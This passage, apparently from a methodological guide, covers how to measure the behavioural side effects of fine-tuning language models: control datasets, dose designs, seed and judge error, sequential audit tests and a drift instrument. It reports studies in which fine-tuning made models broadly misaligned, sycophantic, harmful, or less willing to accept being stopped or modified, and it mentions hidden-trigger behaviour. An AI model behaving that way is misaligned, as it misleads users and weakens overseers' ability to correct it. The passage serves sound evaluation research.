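Any such fine-tuning would cause 3 of the 15 points, and the content of the target data causes the other 12. A company should use the full 15 points when deciding whether to release the model, but only the 12 when deciding whether to discard the data.

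The subtraction is always possible, but interpreting the results as separate effects of the content and of "any such fine-tuning" requires assumptions. One is that this placebo represents "any such fine-tuning". A different neutral dataset might have given 6% or 11%, and then the content would account for 14 points or 9. Another is that training has the same general effect when the data include the target content. If the target data do harm only because further training has already weakened the model's earlier safety training, the 12 points are a joint effect of the content and the further training.

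The general effect can also offset part of the content effect. *Small edits, large models* (2026) describes a test in which one copy of a model, the target, was trained on text about animal welfare and another on control text. The outcome was perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a passage, so lower is better. On animal-welfare text the base model scored 11.9, the control copy 12.4 and the target copy 8.4. The total effect, measured against the base model, is an improvement of 3.5. The content effect, measured against the control copy, is an improvement of 4.0, because the control training made the model slightly worse. A comparison with the base model alone would have underestimated the content effect.

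The effect of fine-tuning on neutral data depends on the starting model as well as the data, so researchers can't subtract one fixed amount for it. Fine-tuning on Dolly made most of the models in the toxicity study more toxic. But *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that a small amount of benign data, even on a topic unrelated to alignment, could restore a model that earlier fine-tuning had made harmful.

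Scrambling the target data is another way to make a placebo. *Form, Not Content?* (2026) used this method in a study of whether small code models can learn to repair their own errors. The target adapter learnt from tasks paired with their own content, while the placebo adapter learnt from the same kind of material with each task paired with another task's content. The training objective, amount of data and settings were identical. If both adapters improve a model equally, the improvement can't come from matching the right content to the right task. It may come from learning what a repair looks like. A scrambled placebo matches the target data's vocabulary and length better than any separate neutral dataset could, but it also contains wrong answers, which may have their own effects on the model.

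### Changing one feature of the data

Even a good placebo dataset may have little in common with the target data besides size and format. A closer control uses the target data with one feature changed. This rules out other properties of the target data, such as its subject or difficulty, as the cause of the change in behavior.

The best-known example concerns emergent misalignment, a side effect that Betley and colleagues named in 2025 (*Nature* published a later version of their paper in 2026). They fine-tuned models, including GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, on examples in which the assistant writes code with security flaws. The tuned models then gave harmful and toxic answers to ordinary questions unrelated to code.

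*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) describes the two controls. One used secure code. The other used the same insecure answers, but changed the user's request to say that the code was for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching or testing a security scanner. Neither control produced the broad misalignment. The first result rules out the explanation that any training on code damages a model's general behaviour, and the second rules out the explanation that flawed code is harmful to learn from whatever the reason for writing it. The remaining explanation is the combination of flawed code and a request that gives no good reason for it.

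*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a later benchmark, applies the secure-code idea much more widely. It pairs all but one of its harmful datasets with a control that has the same prompts, subject and format but different answers. The aggregate shift in behaviour was 0.233 after training on the harmful answers and close to zero after training on the controls. However, Ministral 3 14B shifted by 0.275 after training on secure code, more than the aggregate for the harmful datasets. No other control exceeded 0.090. The paired runs differed in their random seeds as well as their answers, so this result may be due to chance. Repeated training runs could check this. Someone who had studied only Ministral 3 14B, with only the base model as a control, could have reported that secure code causes misalignment.

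The reverse design keeps the content and changes the format. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text linked to the misaligned behaviour and found recurring stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on synthetic instructions and answers based on the same content did. So harmful content alone was not enough, and a placebo in a different format from the target data would not have shown this. The synthetic pairs also differ from the documents in authorship and style, so the question-and-answer format may not be the only reason for the different results.

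### Training in the opposite direction

Researchers can compare the fine-tuned model with one trained on data meant to move the behaviour the other way. For example, if a model becomes less accurate after training on warm answers, they can train a second copy on cold answers to the same conversations. If the second copy stays accurate, this rules out the explanation that any change of style, or any training on these conversations, would have reduced accuracy.

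In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite chatbot replies from real conversations with people to sound warmer without changing the content. The dataset had 1,617 conversations with 3,667 replies, according to an earlier preprint of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025). They fine-tuned five models on it, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, and then asked each fine-tuned model and its original version the same questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

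The warm models' error rate was 7.43 percentage points higher than the originals' on average. The increase ranged from 4.9 points on trivia to 8.6 on medicine. When the user expressed a false belief along with the question, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, except that Llama 8B scored 8.6 points lower on MMLU.

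As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations, but with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. These cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below. They were consistently lower than the warm models', and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of test conditions.

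This is good evidence that the direction of the change in style matters. But a cold-trained model is not a placebo, because coldness may have an effect of its own. Let g be the increase in errors that comes with any such fine-tuning, a the increase from the warm style and b the reduction from the cold style. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{warm}}=g+a,\qquad \Delta_{\text{cold}}=g-b$$

Subtracting one from the other removes g and leaves a + b. However, a cold model that performs just like the original does not show that g is zero. If training added 4 points of error and the cold style removed 4, the cold model would look unchanged, and 4 of the warm model's 7 extra points would come from the training itself rather than from warmth. Training on the original replies without rewriting them would measure g, but the study's four follow-up analyses don't include this.

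Another of those analyses partly fills the gap. Ibrahim and colleagues told untuned models to be warm in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. In the preprint, this also made Llama 70B and Qwen 32B less accurate, though less strongly and consistently than fine-tuning did. This involved no training, so g cannot explain the drop in accuracy.

### Left-leaning and right-leaning economics

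Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, used both opposite data and a middle condition. They wrote 200 economics questions and had each one answered from the right, from the left and in a balanced way, always in dry academic prose. They fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4.1 on each set of answers and tested the copies on subjects absent from the training data, such as criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste. A judge model scored how far each answer leaned, with rightward shifts negative.

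Across those other subjects, the right-leaning data moved the model by −0.19 on average and the left-leaning data by +0.17. The paper's term for this effect is ideological generalisation. The matched pair rules out the explanation that training on economics or academic prose moves a model in one political direction regardless of the answers' slant. If the opposing slants had equally strong effects, the shift common to both datasets is the midpoint of the two averages, only −0.01. Gemma 3 12B moved in the same directions but less, by −0.04 and +0.09.

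Graham and colleagues also included questions with no obvious political side, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious. The answers to these questions barely changed. Such questions, called negative controls, test whether the measure picks up changes where the suspected cause should have no effect.

The balanced model worked less well as a control because it also ended up to the right of GPT-4.1. Graham and colleagues conclude that "balanced" economics still has right-leaning implications compared with the answers GPT-4.1 normally gives. Using the balanced model as the control instead of GPT-4.1 therefore makes the estimated effect of the right-leaning data smaller and that of the left-leaning data larger.

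The matched pair is even more informative about extreme answers. Graham and colleagues used two more sets of 85 prompts, one to probe hard-right views and the other hard-left views. The judge scored each answer from 0 (no extreme content) to 1.

| Model | Hard-right prompts | Hard-left prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 before fine-tuning | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| After right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
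| After left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |

Both kinds of training raised both scores. On the hard-left prompts, the right-leaning data added 0.20 and the left-leaning data 0.26. If the two datasets have equal and opposite ideological effects, the shared effect is 0.23 and the effect of direction is only 0.03. On the hard-right prompts, the shared effect is about 0.14 and the effect of direction about 0.05. Most of the increase in extremity therefore seems to come from something the datasets share. Many of the prompts invite extreme content, and the shared academic style may have made the models more willing to produce it. The shared effect is visible only when the two fine-tuned models are compared with each other, because comparing either one with GPT-4.1 alone would make the increase look purely ideological.

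The study's food-safety experiment tested the role of style directly. One dataset kept scientifically accurate answers but put them in the voice of a wellness magazine, with talk of purity and contamination. Training on this dataset was enough to make GPT-4.1 push back less when users described dangerous delusions, lowering its score from 0.74 to 0.58. Training instead on false food-safety claims had a larger effect, lowering the score to 0.10.

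The negative controls failed in this experiment. The magazine-style model's score rose by 0.27 on the neutral questions and by only 0.21 on questions about science, on a scale where more credulous or wellness-flavoured language scores higher. The judge was probably responding at least partly to the tone, which had spread to every subject.

### A graded dose

If a feature of the data causes a behaviour, more of the feature should usually cause more of the behaviour. A researcher can test this by mixing target and placebo data in different proportions while keeping the total constant. In the invented example, the unwanted behaviour occurs in 8% of answers after training on placebo data alone and 20% after training on target data alone. Suppose the rate is 11% when a quarter of the data is target data and 14% when half is. These results would be hard to explain by a fault in one training run,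 or by an accidental difference between the two datasets that doesn't vary with the mixture.

The total number of training examples has to stay the same across models. If a researcher trains one model on 100 suspect examples and another on 400, the second also gets four times as much training. A rising curve could then reflect the amount of training alone, which a placebo series of matching sizes would reveal. The curve need not be straight, since a side effect might appear only above some threshold. A flat stretch at low doses can help a developer judge how much suspect material a dataset can safely contain.

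*Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) comes close to this design in a study of grammar. English speakers say "donate money to the museum" and rarely "donate the museum money". To test whether GPT-2 learns such preferences from the patterns in its data, the study trained it on data that strengthened, weakened or reversed the pattern, and on control data, with five random seeds for each. The study's measure of preference changed by an average of +0.73 when the pattern was strengthened, −0.43 when it was weakened and −0.29 when it was reversed, compared with +0.03 for the control. The directions were as predicted in every run.

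These four conditions do not form a simple dose curve, though. The reversed data moved the model less than the weakened data did, when one might expect it to move the model more. The conditions may differ in ways other than strength, so mixtures of the same two datasets are easier to interpret.

Graham and colleagues mixed their economics data one to one with ordinary assistant data to test a remedy, but the mixture also serves as a rough second dose. The left-leaning mixture kept about half of the original shift, and the shift remained significant in all ten subject areas. The right-leaning mixture had a significant effect in only two. Two doses are too few to tell whether the right-leaning data have an effect only above a threshold or whether assistant data counteract them more strongly.

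### When matched data are not quite matched

One objection to matched datasets is that they always differ in more than the intended feature. In the warmth study, for example, the cold replies were meant to be concise as well as unemotional, and the preprint's instructions for writing them also banned words such as "we" and "together". Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth. The left- and right-leaning economics answers may also have differed in how likely GPT-4.1 was to produce them. Language models tend to lean left, so the right-leaning answers were probably further from what the model would have written before fine-tuning, and training on less likely answers usually changes the weights more.

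The objection is correct, and more careful editing can't fully answer it, because changing a text's warmth means changing its words, which also changes other things. Experiments on prompts face the same difficulty when they have to put a patient's gender into words.

Researchers can use several imperfect controls that have different flaws. The secure-code control changes the answers, so they may also differ from the insecure ones in length or difficulty. The teaching control keeps the insecure answers, so length and difficulty cannot explain why that training was harmless. It instead adds a teaching purpose to the requests, but the secure-code control was harmless without one. A rival explanation has to account for both results, and most of the obvious ones fail to explain at least one of them.

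This works only if the controls don't share a flaw, and here they might. An aligned model may assign a higher probability to secure code, and to insecure code requested for teaching, than to insecure code given without a justification. In that case the harmful dataset would have changed the weights more than either control, and its effect might come from the size of the change. Giordani's measurements don't settle whether it does. He found that the same insecure answers produced different, often opposed, training signals depending on the request. But he subtracted the average signal before comparing them, and if that average covers both datasets, even a modest consistent difference will make them look opposed. A more direct check is to measure the probability the base model assigns to each dataset's answers before training, then add a harmless control whose answers are as improbable as the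 harmful dataset's.

Flawed controls can also set limits on an effect. In the invented example, suppose one placebo gives 6% but is so bland that it probably understates the general effect of training. Another gives 11% but accidentally includes a little of the suspect content, so it probably overstates that effect. The content of the target data then accounts for between 9 and 14 of the 15 points, a range that is easier to defend than a single figure of 12.

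Finally, a set of controls that excludes an explanation for one base model may not exclude it for another. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, secure code was nearly harmless for all but one model. Researchers can find such exceptions by repeating the whole set of controls on several base models and exchanging the same datasets between them.

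## Telling an effect from chance and from judging error

Even with a good control, a difference between two models may come from chance or judging error. Other prompts might have given a different result, and so might other answers to the same prompts, because decoding, the step in which a model picks each word, is partly random. Another training seed would have produced a slightly different model. The judge model, the language model that scores the answers, may also have scored some of them wrongly.

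| Source of error | How to measure it | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of prompts | Compare the results from prompt to prompt | More prompts, and the same prompts for both models |
| Random decoding | Give the same model the same prompts again | More answers per prompt |
| Training seed | Repeat the fine-tuning with new seeds | More training runs |
| Judge model | Score the same answers again, and check the scores against human labels | Repeated scoring for random mistakes, a better judge for consistent ones |

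Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a model once and collects 10,000 answers from it. If this seed happened to produce a model two points worse than the training recipe's average, averaging over the answers can't remove that gap, because they all come from the same weights. The researcher also can't estimate how much scores vary between seeds without training again.

### Prompts and random answers

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. As a rule of thumb, a difference of more than two standard errors is hard to put down to chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions of a benchmark as draws from an unlimited pool of similar ones. If a model answers each of n questions K times, the variance of its average score (the square of the standard error) is

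$$\mathrm{Var}=\frac{1}{n}\Bigl(\mathrm{Var}(x)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{K}\Bigr)$$

where x is the model's long-run score on a question and σᵢ² is the variance of single answers to question i. More answers per question shrink only the second term. In one of Miller's examples, the questions range evenly from hopeless to certain, so the first term is 1/12 and the second 1/6. Two answers per question then cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

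Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the randomness with less computation. On a true-or-false test, the model would then always get a question right if it used to answer it correctly 60% of the time, and always get it wrong if it used to answer it correctly 40% of the time. In the same example, this raises the first term from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the total variance of single answers before the change, and sampling more answers per question can no longer reduce it.

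Giving both models the same prompts helps more, because a hard prompt tends to be hard for both. In the earlier example with 100 questions, fine-tuning repaired 15 answers and broke 10. Treating the two scores as separate samples gives a standard error of 6.8 points for the difference, while using the difference on each question gives 5.0. The 5-point gain on those 100 questions is one standard error, so it is weak evidence of a gain on other questions of the same kind.

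*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimates how much pairing and repeated answers help on HumanEval, which has only 164 problems. For typical models that solve about half the problems, the smallest difference that a comparison of two separate averages can detect is about 11 points. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with many answers per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4 points. Across many benchmarks, Wang found that random decoding usually adds more error to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does.

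These calculations assume that the questions are independent, but a model's answers to questions about the same passage, or to paraphrases of one question, tend to be right or wrong together. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the standard error tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34, once the calculation accounted for this.

### A rise from 0.4% to 0.9%

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, asks whether a rise in misaligned answers from 0.4% to 0.9% is a real change. With 1,000 answers per model, each to a different prompt, the comparison rests on 4 unwanted answers against 9. The standard error of the difference is

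$$\sqrt{\frac{0.004\times0.996}{1000}+\frac{0.009\times0.991}{1000}}\approx0.0036$$

or 0.36 percentage points. The difference of 0.5 points is about 1.4 standard errors, so chance could easily have produced it. Kaplan calculates that a study needs about 4,000 independent answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting such a rise.

Even 4,000 answers would only settle whether these two models differ. A claim about the training data needs another term. Suppose each arm of the experiment (each training condition, d) has R training runs with m answers per run. If p_d is the average rate of unwanted answers and σ_d is the standard deviation between runs, then

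$$\mathrm{SE}^2=\sum_{d=0,1}\left[\frac{\sigma_d^2}{R}+\frac{p_d(1-p_d)}{R\,m}\right]$$

More answers per run shrink the second term and leave the first untouched. With three runs per arm, 1,000 answers each and a standard deviation of 0.4 points between runs, the standard error in percentage points is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times0.4^2}{3}+\frac{0.36^2}{3}}\approx0.39$$

The researcher now has three times as many answers, but the standard error has gone up slightly because the first figure, 0.36, left out the variation between runs. With that variation included, the standard error for one run per arm would have been 0.67, so the two extra runs did reduce it. The difference is still only 1.3 standard errors, though. Three runs also give a poor estimate of the standard deviation, so the usual threshold of two standard errors should rise to nearly three.

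With one run per arm, even an unlimited number of answers would reduce the standard error only to 0.57 points, which is larger than the half-point rise. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, the study would need about 14 runs per arm with 1,000 answers per run, or about 10 runs per arm with unlimited answers.

If the control is the untouched base model, σ₀ is zero. If every run uses the same prompts, the runs share part of the error from choosing those prompts, and adding runs doesn't reduce that part.

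The standard deviation of 0.4 is invented, but real variation between runs can be large. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning recipe with different seeds, which changed the adapter's starting values and the order of the data. The benchmark stayed the same, and the models always chose the most probable word. For a benchmark of 1,000 questions, the choice of questions alone gives a margin of 3.4 points either way. Variation between training runs was roughly twice as large. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports that scores for cognitive biases can also change with the seed, from near zero to much higher values.

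Retraining costs money, so researchers often repeat a cheaper step instead. *SHARD* (2026), which proposes a safety training method, kept each trained adapter fixed and drew five answers to each of 50 prompts. The results varied by only a few points. The paper acknowledges that this measures only decoding error and is not a substitute for retraining under several seeds.

### One hundred and fifty checkpoints

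In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured how much safety scores change when a researcher varies details that seem unimportant. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on two harmless instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, cut to the same number of examples. They trained each combination of model and dataset with five random seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs (passes through the data), for a total of 100 checkpoints. They produced another 50 by training Llama on its own answers to the same instructions.

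The test was SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests, and the harmfulness score was the share of requests that a model fulfilled. Fine-tuning on the original datasets raised this score in every case, but the size of the increase depended on the seed. The gap between seeds was widest for Llama trained on Dolly for four epochs, which scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another.

A gap of nine points between the best and worst of five runs suggests a standard deviation of about four points. Random decoding on 440 prompts can produce a standard deviation of at most two points, so much of the gap probably comes from training. This is the largest gap the researchers found, so other combinations varied less.

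More epochs either raised the score or left it high. The Llama models scored higher on average at temperature 0.7 than at zero, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with one run at each temperature could have concluded the opposite. For Mistral, temperature made no visible difference. When Fraser and colleagues tested the same model five times at temperature 0.7, scores generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for base models. An error margin measured on a base model may therefore be too small for the fine-tuned one.

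Models trained on Llama's own answers were far less harmful than those trained on the original answers. Training on Llama's answers is a form of placebo, and the result suggests that the unfamiliar content or format of the original data caused most of the harm. The paper describes both starting models as instruction-tuned, but its links lead to the pretrained versions. If the experiments used the pretrained versions, part of the rise in harmfulness may come from models learning to answer requests at all.

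### Judges that misread the answers

In a sequel from the same research group, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) examined the measurement itself more closely. They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on five harmless datasets and tested them on 1,840 unsafe prompts from four benchmarks. Two judges assessed the answers. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, marked them as safe or unsafe, and SORRY-Bench's own classifier marked whether the model had complied.

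One dataset, ARC, consists of multiple-choice science questions whose answers are single letters. Qwen models trained on it also tended to reply to unsafe requests with a single letter. Llama Guard marked many of these replies as unsafe, although a single letter can hardly help anyone do harm. At the checkpoints with the best ARC accuracy, the measured rate of harmful answers had risen from 27.0% before fine-tuning to 48.7% for Qwen3 4B, and from 6.8% to 35.8% for Qwen3 8B. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that these increases reflected a loss of ability rather than a loss of safety. They recommend measuring the perplexity of the answers alongside every safety score, because incoherent answers usually have high perplexity.

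The two judges also disagreed about coherent answers. After training on Alpaca, the 1B Llama's harmfulness fell between the first and last epochs according to Llama Guard, while its compliance rose overall according to the SORRY-Bench classifier. Both may be right, since a model can comply with a request without saying anything dangerous. The disagreement may also help explain why the 2025 study, which used the compliance classifier, found that the damage persisted or grew over the epochs, while its successor, which relied mainly on Llama Guard, found that it usually faded after the first epoch or two.

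Changing the benchmark could reverse the result as well. After training on GSM8K, the 8B Llama scored as much less harmful than before on SORRY-Bench but more harmful on BeaverTails-Intent, a set of 500 clearly harmful prompts. Llama Guard was the judge in both cases.

A little algebra shows when judging errors matter. Suppose a judge catches a share s of the unwanted answers and wrongly flags a share f of the acceptable ones. If the true rate of unwanted answers is p, the judge will report

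$$q=f+(s-f)\,p$$

If s and f are the same for both models, the false alarms cancel when we subtract one rate from the other, and the reported effect is (s − f) times the true one. Judging errors then make the effect look smaller but don't create one. But if fine-tuning changes the style of the answers, f may change too. Even with no change in behaviour, a rise in f from 1.0% to 1.5% would add about half a percentage point to the reported rate, as much as the whole rise from 0.4% to 0.9%. To check for this, researchers can label a sample of answers from each model by hand, without knowing which model wrote them, and compare the judge's mistakes on the two samples.

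### The behavioural-shift test of 2024

Developers often want to check a model after every update and stop as soon as they have enough evidence. With an ordinary significance test, checking after every batch of answers and stopping at the first result below the 5% threshold produces false alarms far more than 5% of the time. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a test that stays valid under constant checking. It needs only the models' answers, so an outside auditor can run it.

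The test takes the form of a bet against the claim that behaviour has stayed the same:

1. The auditor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and chooses a false-alarm rate α, such as 5%.
2. Both models answer the same new prompt, and a scoring function gives each answer a score between 0 and 1, for instance for toxicity. Call the old model's score b and the new model's score b′.
3. A small neural network, φ, which has learnt from earlier rounds only, turns each score into a bet.
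4. The auditor multiplies the wealth by

$$S=\frac{1+\varphi(b)-\varphi(b')}{e^{\varepsilon}}$$

5. If the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a rate of 5%, the auditor stops and declares a shift. Otherwise the network trains on the new scores as well, and the next round begins.

The tolerance, ε, is the largest change the auditor will accept. The test measures change as the largest average gap between φ(b) and φ(b′) that any permitted network could produce. If this gap is at most ε, the numerator of the fraction averages at most 1 + ε, which is never more than e^ε. The wealth then does not grow on average, so by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however often the auditor checks.

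Suppose φ gives 0.1 for the old model's score and −0.1 for the new model's score in every round. With zero tolerance, the wealth grows by a factor of 1.2 each round and passes 20 after 17 rounds. With a tolerance of 0.1, the factor falls to about 1.09, and the wealth takes 37 rounds to pass 20.

Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three models by fine-tuning and saved ten checkpoints of each. With its tolerance set to zero and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected a change almost 80% of the time even in the Llama 3 8B checkpoints closest to the original. It needed fewer prompts to detect larger changes. When it compared models with themselves, it raised false alarms less than 5% of the time.

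They also suggested choosing the tolerance by measuring how much a harmless change moves the scores. Changing the sampling settings for Llama 3 gave a distance of 0.0038. With that tolerance, the test still detected the rise in toxicity in all five copies they had fine-tuned on collections of ordinary tasks. The most toxic copy, whose tasks included turning code into text and detecting stereotypes, was further from the original than a version someone had deliberately trained to refuse less.

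The guarantee covers chance variation from the prompts and the decoding, but not from the training seed, because the test compares two particular models. The test also takes the scoring function's scores as given, including any consistent mistakes. Richter and colleagues also warn that the test may miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances, such as in response to a hidden trigger phrase.

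### The calibrated drift instrument of 2026

The betting test can flag a change, but it doesn't show how large a change it could have missed. Kaplan's method, published in October 2026, checks a set of test questions the way a laboratory checks a scale, by testing whether it agrees with itself and with known weights.

Thirty questions test whether a model declines to expand its own resources or influence, and thirty test whether it accepts being stopped or modified, each in six paraphrases. Another 35 are harmful requests that the model should refuse. A separate language model classifies each answer as aligned or not, and drift is the change in the share of aligned answers. Because paraphrases of the same question aren't independent, the confidence intervals come from resampling whole questions.

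For the null test, each model answers every prompt twice, and the two sets of answers should differ only by chance. On the self-interest questions, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero for 2 of 40 models and settings, which is the 5% expected by chance. When the classifier scored 600 answers a second time, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. The classifier accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability, and randomness in the models' answers accounted for most of the rest, so adding questions would improve precision more than making the classifier more consistent.

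The null test can't quite show that a judge's consistent biases cancel in a before-and-after comparison, though Kaplan also cites it as evidence that they do. Both sets of answers in the test come from the same model and have the same style, so a judge that misreads the style of a fine-tuned model would still pass.

To test the measurement on known doses of harmful medical advice, Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 6,000 medical questions. The share of correct answers replaced with subtly harmful ones ranged from none to all. Every model received the same amount of training, and the control was the model trained only on correct advice. Qwen can reason in writing before it answers, so Kaplan tested it with and without that reasoning. The table shows the drift on self-interest in percentage points.

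| Share of harmful advice | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | not trained | not trained | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

With reasoning off, Qwen drifts steadily as the share of harmful advice rises, but the same weights show no detectable drift with reasoning on until that share reaches 90%. Reasoning pushes every version of the model towards aligned answers, which leaves less room for differences between versions, but Kaplan argues that this can't hide a drift of 30 points by itself. In a separate experiment, just 256 tokens of reasoning cut the drift from 21 points to 5 when 75% of the advice was harmful.

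Financial advice was used as a second subject to test whether the effect was specific to medicine. Compared with prudent advice, risky advice lowered Llama's score by 41 points and Qwen's, with reasoning on, by 6 points. The Llama result is clear, but the Qwen result is marginal because, after removing replies that took no position on the question, the estimate was −4.5 points with an interval from −9.6 to +0.7, which includes zero.

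Kaplan also measured how far each model's internal activations moved along directions associated with traits such as honesty and power-seeking. The noise floor for these readings, which is the difference between two fine-tunes that differ only in their seed, was as high as 22% of the full shift that harmful advice caused. Using different test prompts changed the readings by only 1% to 3%, so error bars based on the prompts alone would have made the readings look many times more precise than they were.

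The behavioural intervals also leave out variation between seeds, because they come from resampling questions. For Llama trained on harmful advice alone, a second seed gave a drift of −25.3 points instead of −30.6. For Qwen with reasoning on, the two seeds gave −12.1 and −12.4. Most doses had only one run. The steady curve with reasoning off is some evidence that the drift there is not just seed variation, but the exact dose at which Qwen begins to drift with reasoning on is less certain.

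### Testing many outcomes

In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested seven kinds of behaviour. The average across all seven fell by 2.6 points, within the range of chance, while self-interest fell by about 18 points. Looking at each outcome separately prevents changes from cancelling out in the average, but the largest of seven changes tends to be one that chance has exaggerated. Kaplan therefore wrote new questions for the main experiment, where self-interest fell by 12 points.

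Testing more outcomes produces more false positives. If fine-tuning changed nothing and a researcher ran 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the probability of any false positive below 5%, but it misses many real effects.

A few false leads are usually acceptable in a search for side effects, as long as they make up a small share of the findings. This share, averaged over many repetitions of the study, is the false discovery rate. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps it at or below a chosen level q. The procedure uses the p-value of each test, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if fine-tuning had no effect. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last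 position k where the p-value is at most kq/m. The outcomes at that position and all earlier ones count as discoveries.

Here is an invented example with ten outcomes and q = 5%. The four outcomes missing from the table have p-values above 0.2.

| Position | Outcome | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refusal of harmful requests | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| 2 | Length of answers | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| 3 | Agreement with false claims | 0.017 | 0.015 |
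| 4 | Calibration | 0.019 | 0.020 |
| 5 | Following format instructions | 0.038 | 0.025 |
| 6 | Stereotyping | 0.045 | 0.030 |

The fourth p-value is the last one within its limit, so the first four outcomes are discoveries. Agreement with false claims is among them, even though its p-value is above its own limit, because a later outcome's p-value is within its limit. All six outcomes would have counted as effects without any correction, and only the first with the Bonferroni correction.

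The guarantee holds if the p-values are valid and the tests are either independent or have some common kinds of positive correlation. If the researcher trained only one model and ignored variation between seeds, every p-value may be too small and one unusual run could shift several outcomes at once, and the procedure can't correct for either problem.

### An effect not found and an effect shown to be small

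A result that isn't statistically significant can mean that the effect is small or that the test was too weak to find it. In the example of the unwanted answers, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to 1.2 points, even before allowing for different seeds. The data are therefore consistent with both no effect and a rise from 0.4% to 1.6%, four times the original rate. Even if none of 1,000 independent answers were unwanted, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

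To show that an effect is small, a researcher has to say how large a change would matter and then rule out anything larger. An equivalence test does this by checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the effect lies within the chosen range. The interval is 90% because the test checks each end separately at the 5% level. Kaplan reports the narrowest range around zero that would pass, which was 2.9 points either way for Qwen with reasoning on after training on 75% harmful advice, and 8.6 points for Llama after training on correct advice. Neither comparison detected any drift, but only the first can rule out a drift of 5 points.

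Researchers should set the equivalence range before they see the data, because afterward they can always find one that fits the result. Kaplan acknowledges that the 5-point range was not fixed in advance as an equivalence bound.

The tolerance in the betting test serves a different purpose, because that test starts from the assumption that the shift is within the tolerance and checks for evidence against it. If the test finds no such evidence, the reason may only be that the auditor used too few prompts. A developer who wants to show that an update is safe to release needs to start from the opposite assumption, that the shift is too large, and collect enough evidence to reject it.

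A bound also applies only to the settings tested. The 2.9-point bound holds for Qwen with reasoning on. If a customer turns reasoning off to save money, the model is 30 points less aligned on the same questions than one trained on correct advice.

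## Separating the effect of fine-tuning from that of earlier training

When a fine-tuned model shows a bias, fine-tuning may have created the bias, revealed it or left it unchanged. If the base model shows the same bias to the same degree, fine-tuning left it unchanged. It is harder to tell whether fine-tuning created or revealed the bias, because in both cases the bias appears only in the fine-tuned model's answers.

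A bias that appears after fine-tuning may have been created by the fine-tuning dataset, or it may have come from earlier training and only been revealed by fine-tuning. The two cases differ in what would have happened with other data or another base model. If the dataset created the bias, other base models should pick it up from the same data. If the bias came from earlier training, many different datasets should bring it out in this base model but not in others. A developer needs to know which it was, since new data might fix a bias that the dataset created but probably won't fix one that came from earlier training.

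### Crossing two base models with two datasets

A factorial design varies two or more factors and tests every combination. Suppose a researcher fine-tunes base models A and B on datasets X and Y separately, then measures the share of biased answers from each of the four resulting models.

| | Dataset X | Dataset Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model A | 40% | 30% | 35% |
| Base model B | 20% | 10% | 15% |
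| Average | 30% | 20% | |

The main effect of a factor is the difference it makes on average over the levels of the other factor. Writing Y_AX for the rate of base model A trained on dataset X, and so on, the main effects in percentage points are

$$M_{\text{base}}=\frac{Y_{AX}+Y_{AY}}{2}-\frac{Y_{BX}+Y_{BY}}{2}=35-15=20$$

$$M_{\text{data}}=\frac{Y_{AX}+Y_{BX}}{2}-\frac{Y_{AY}+Y_{BY}}{2}=30-20=10$$

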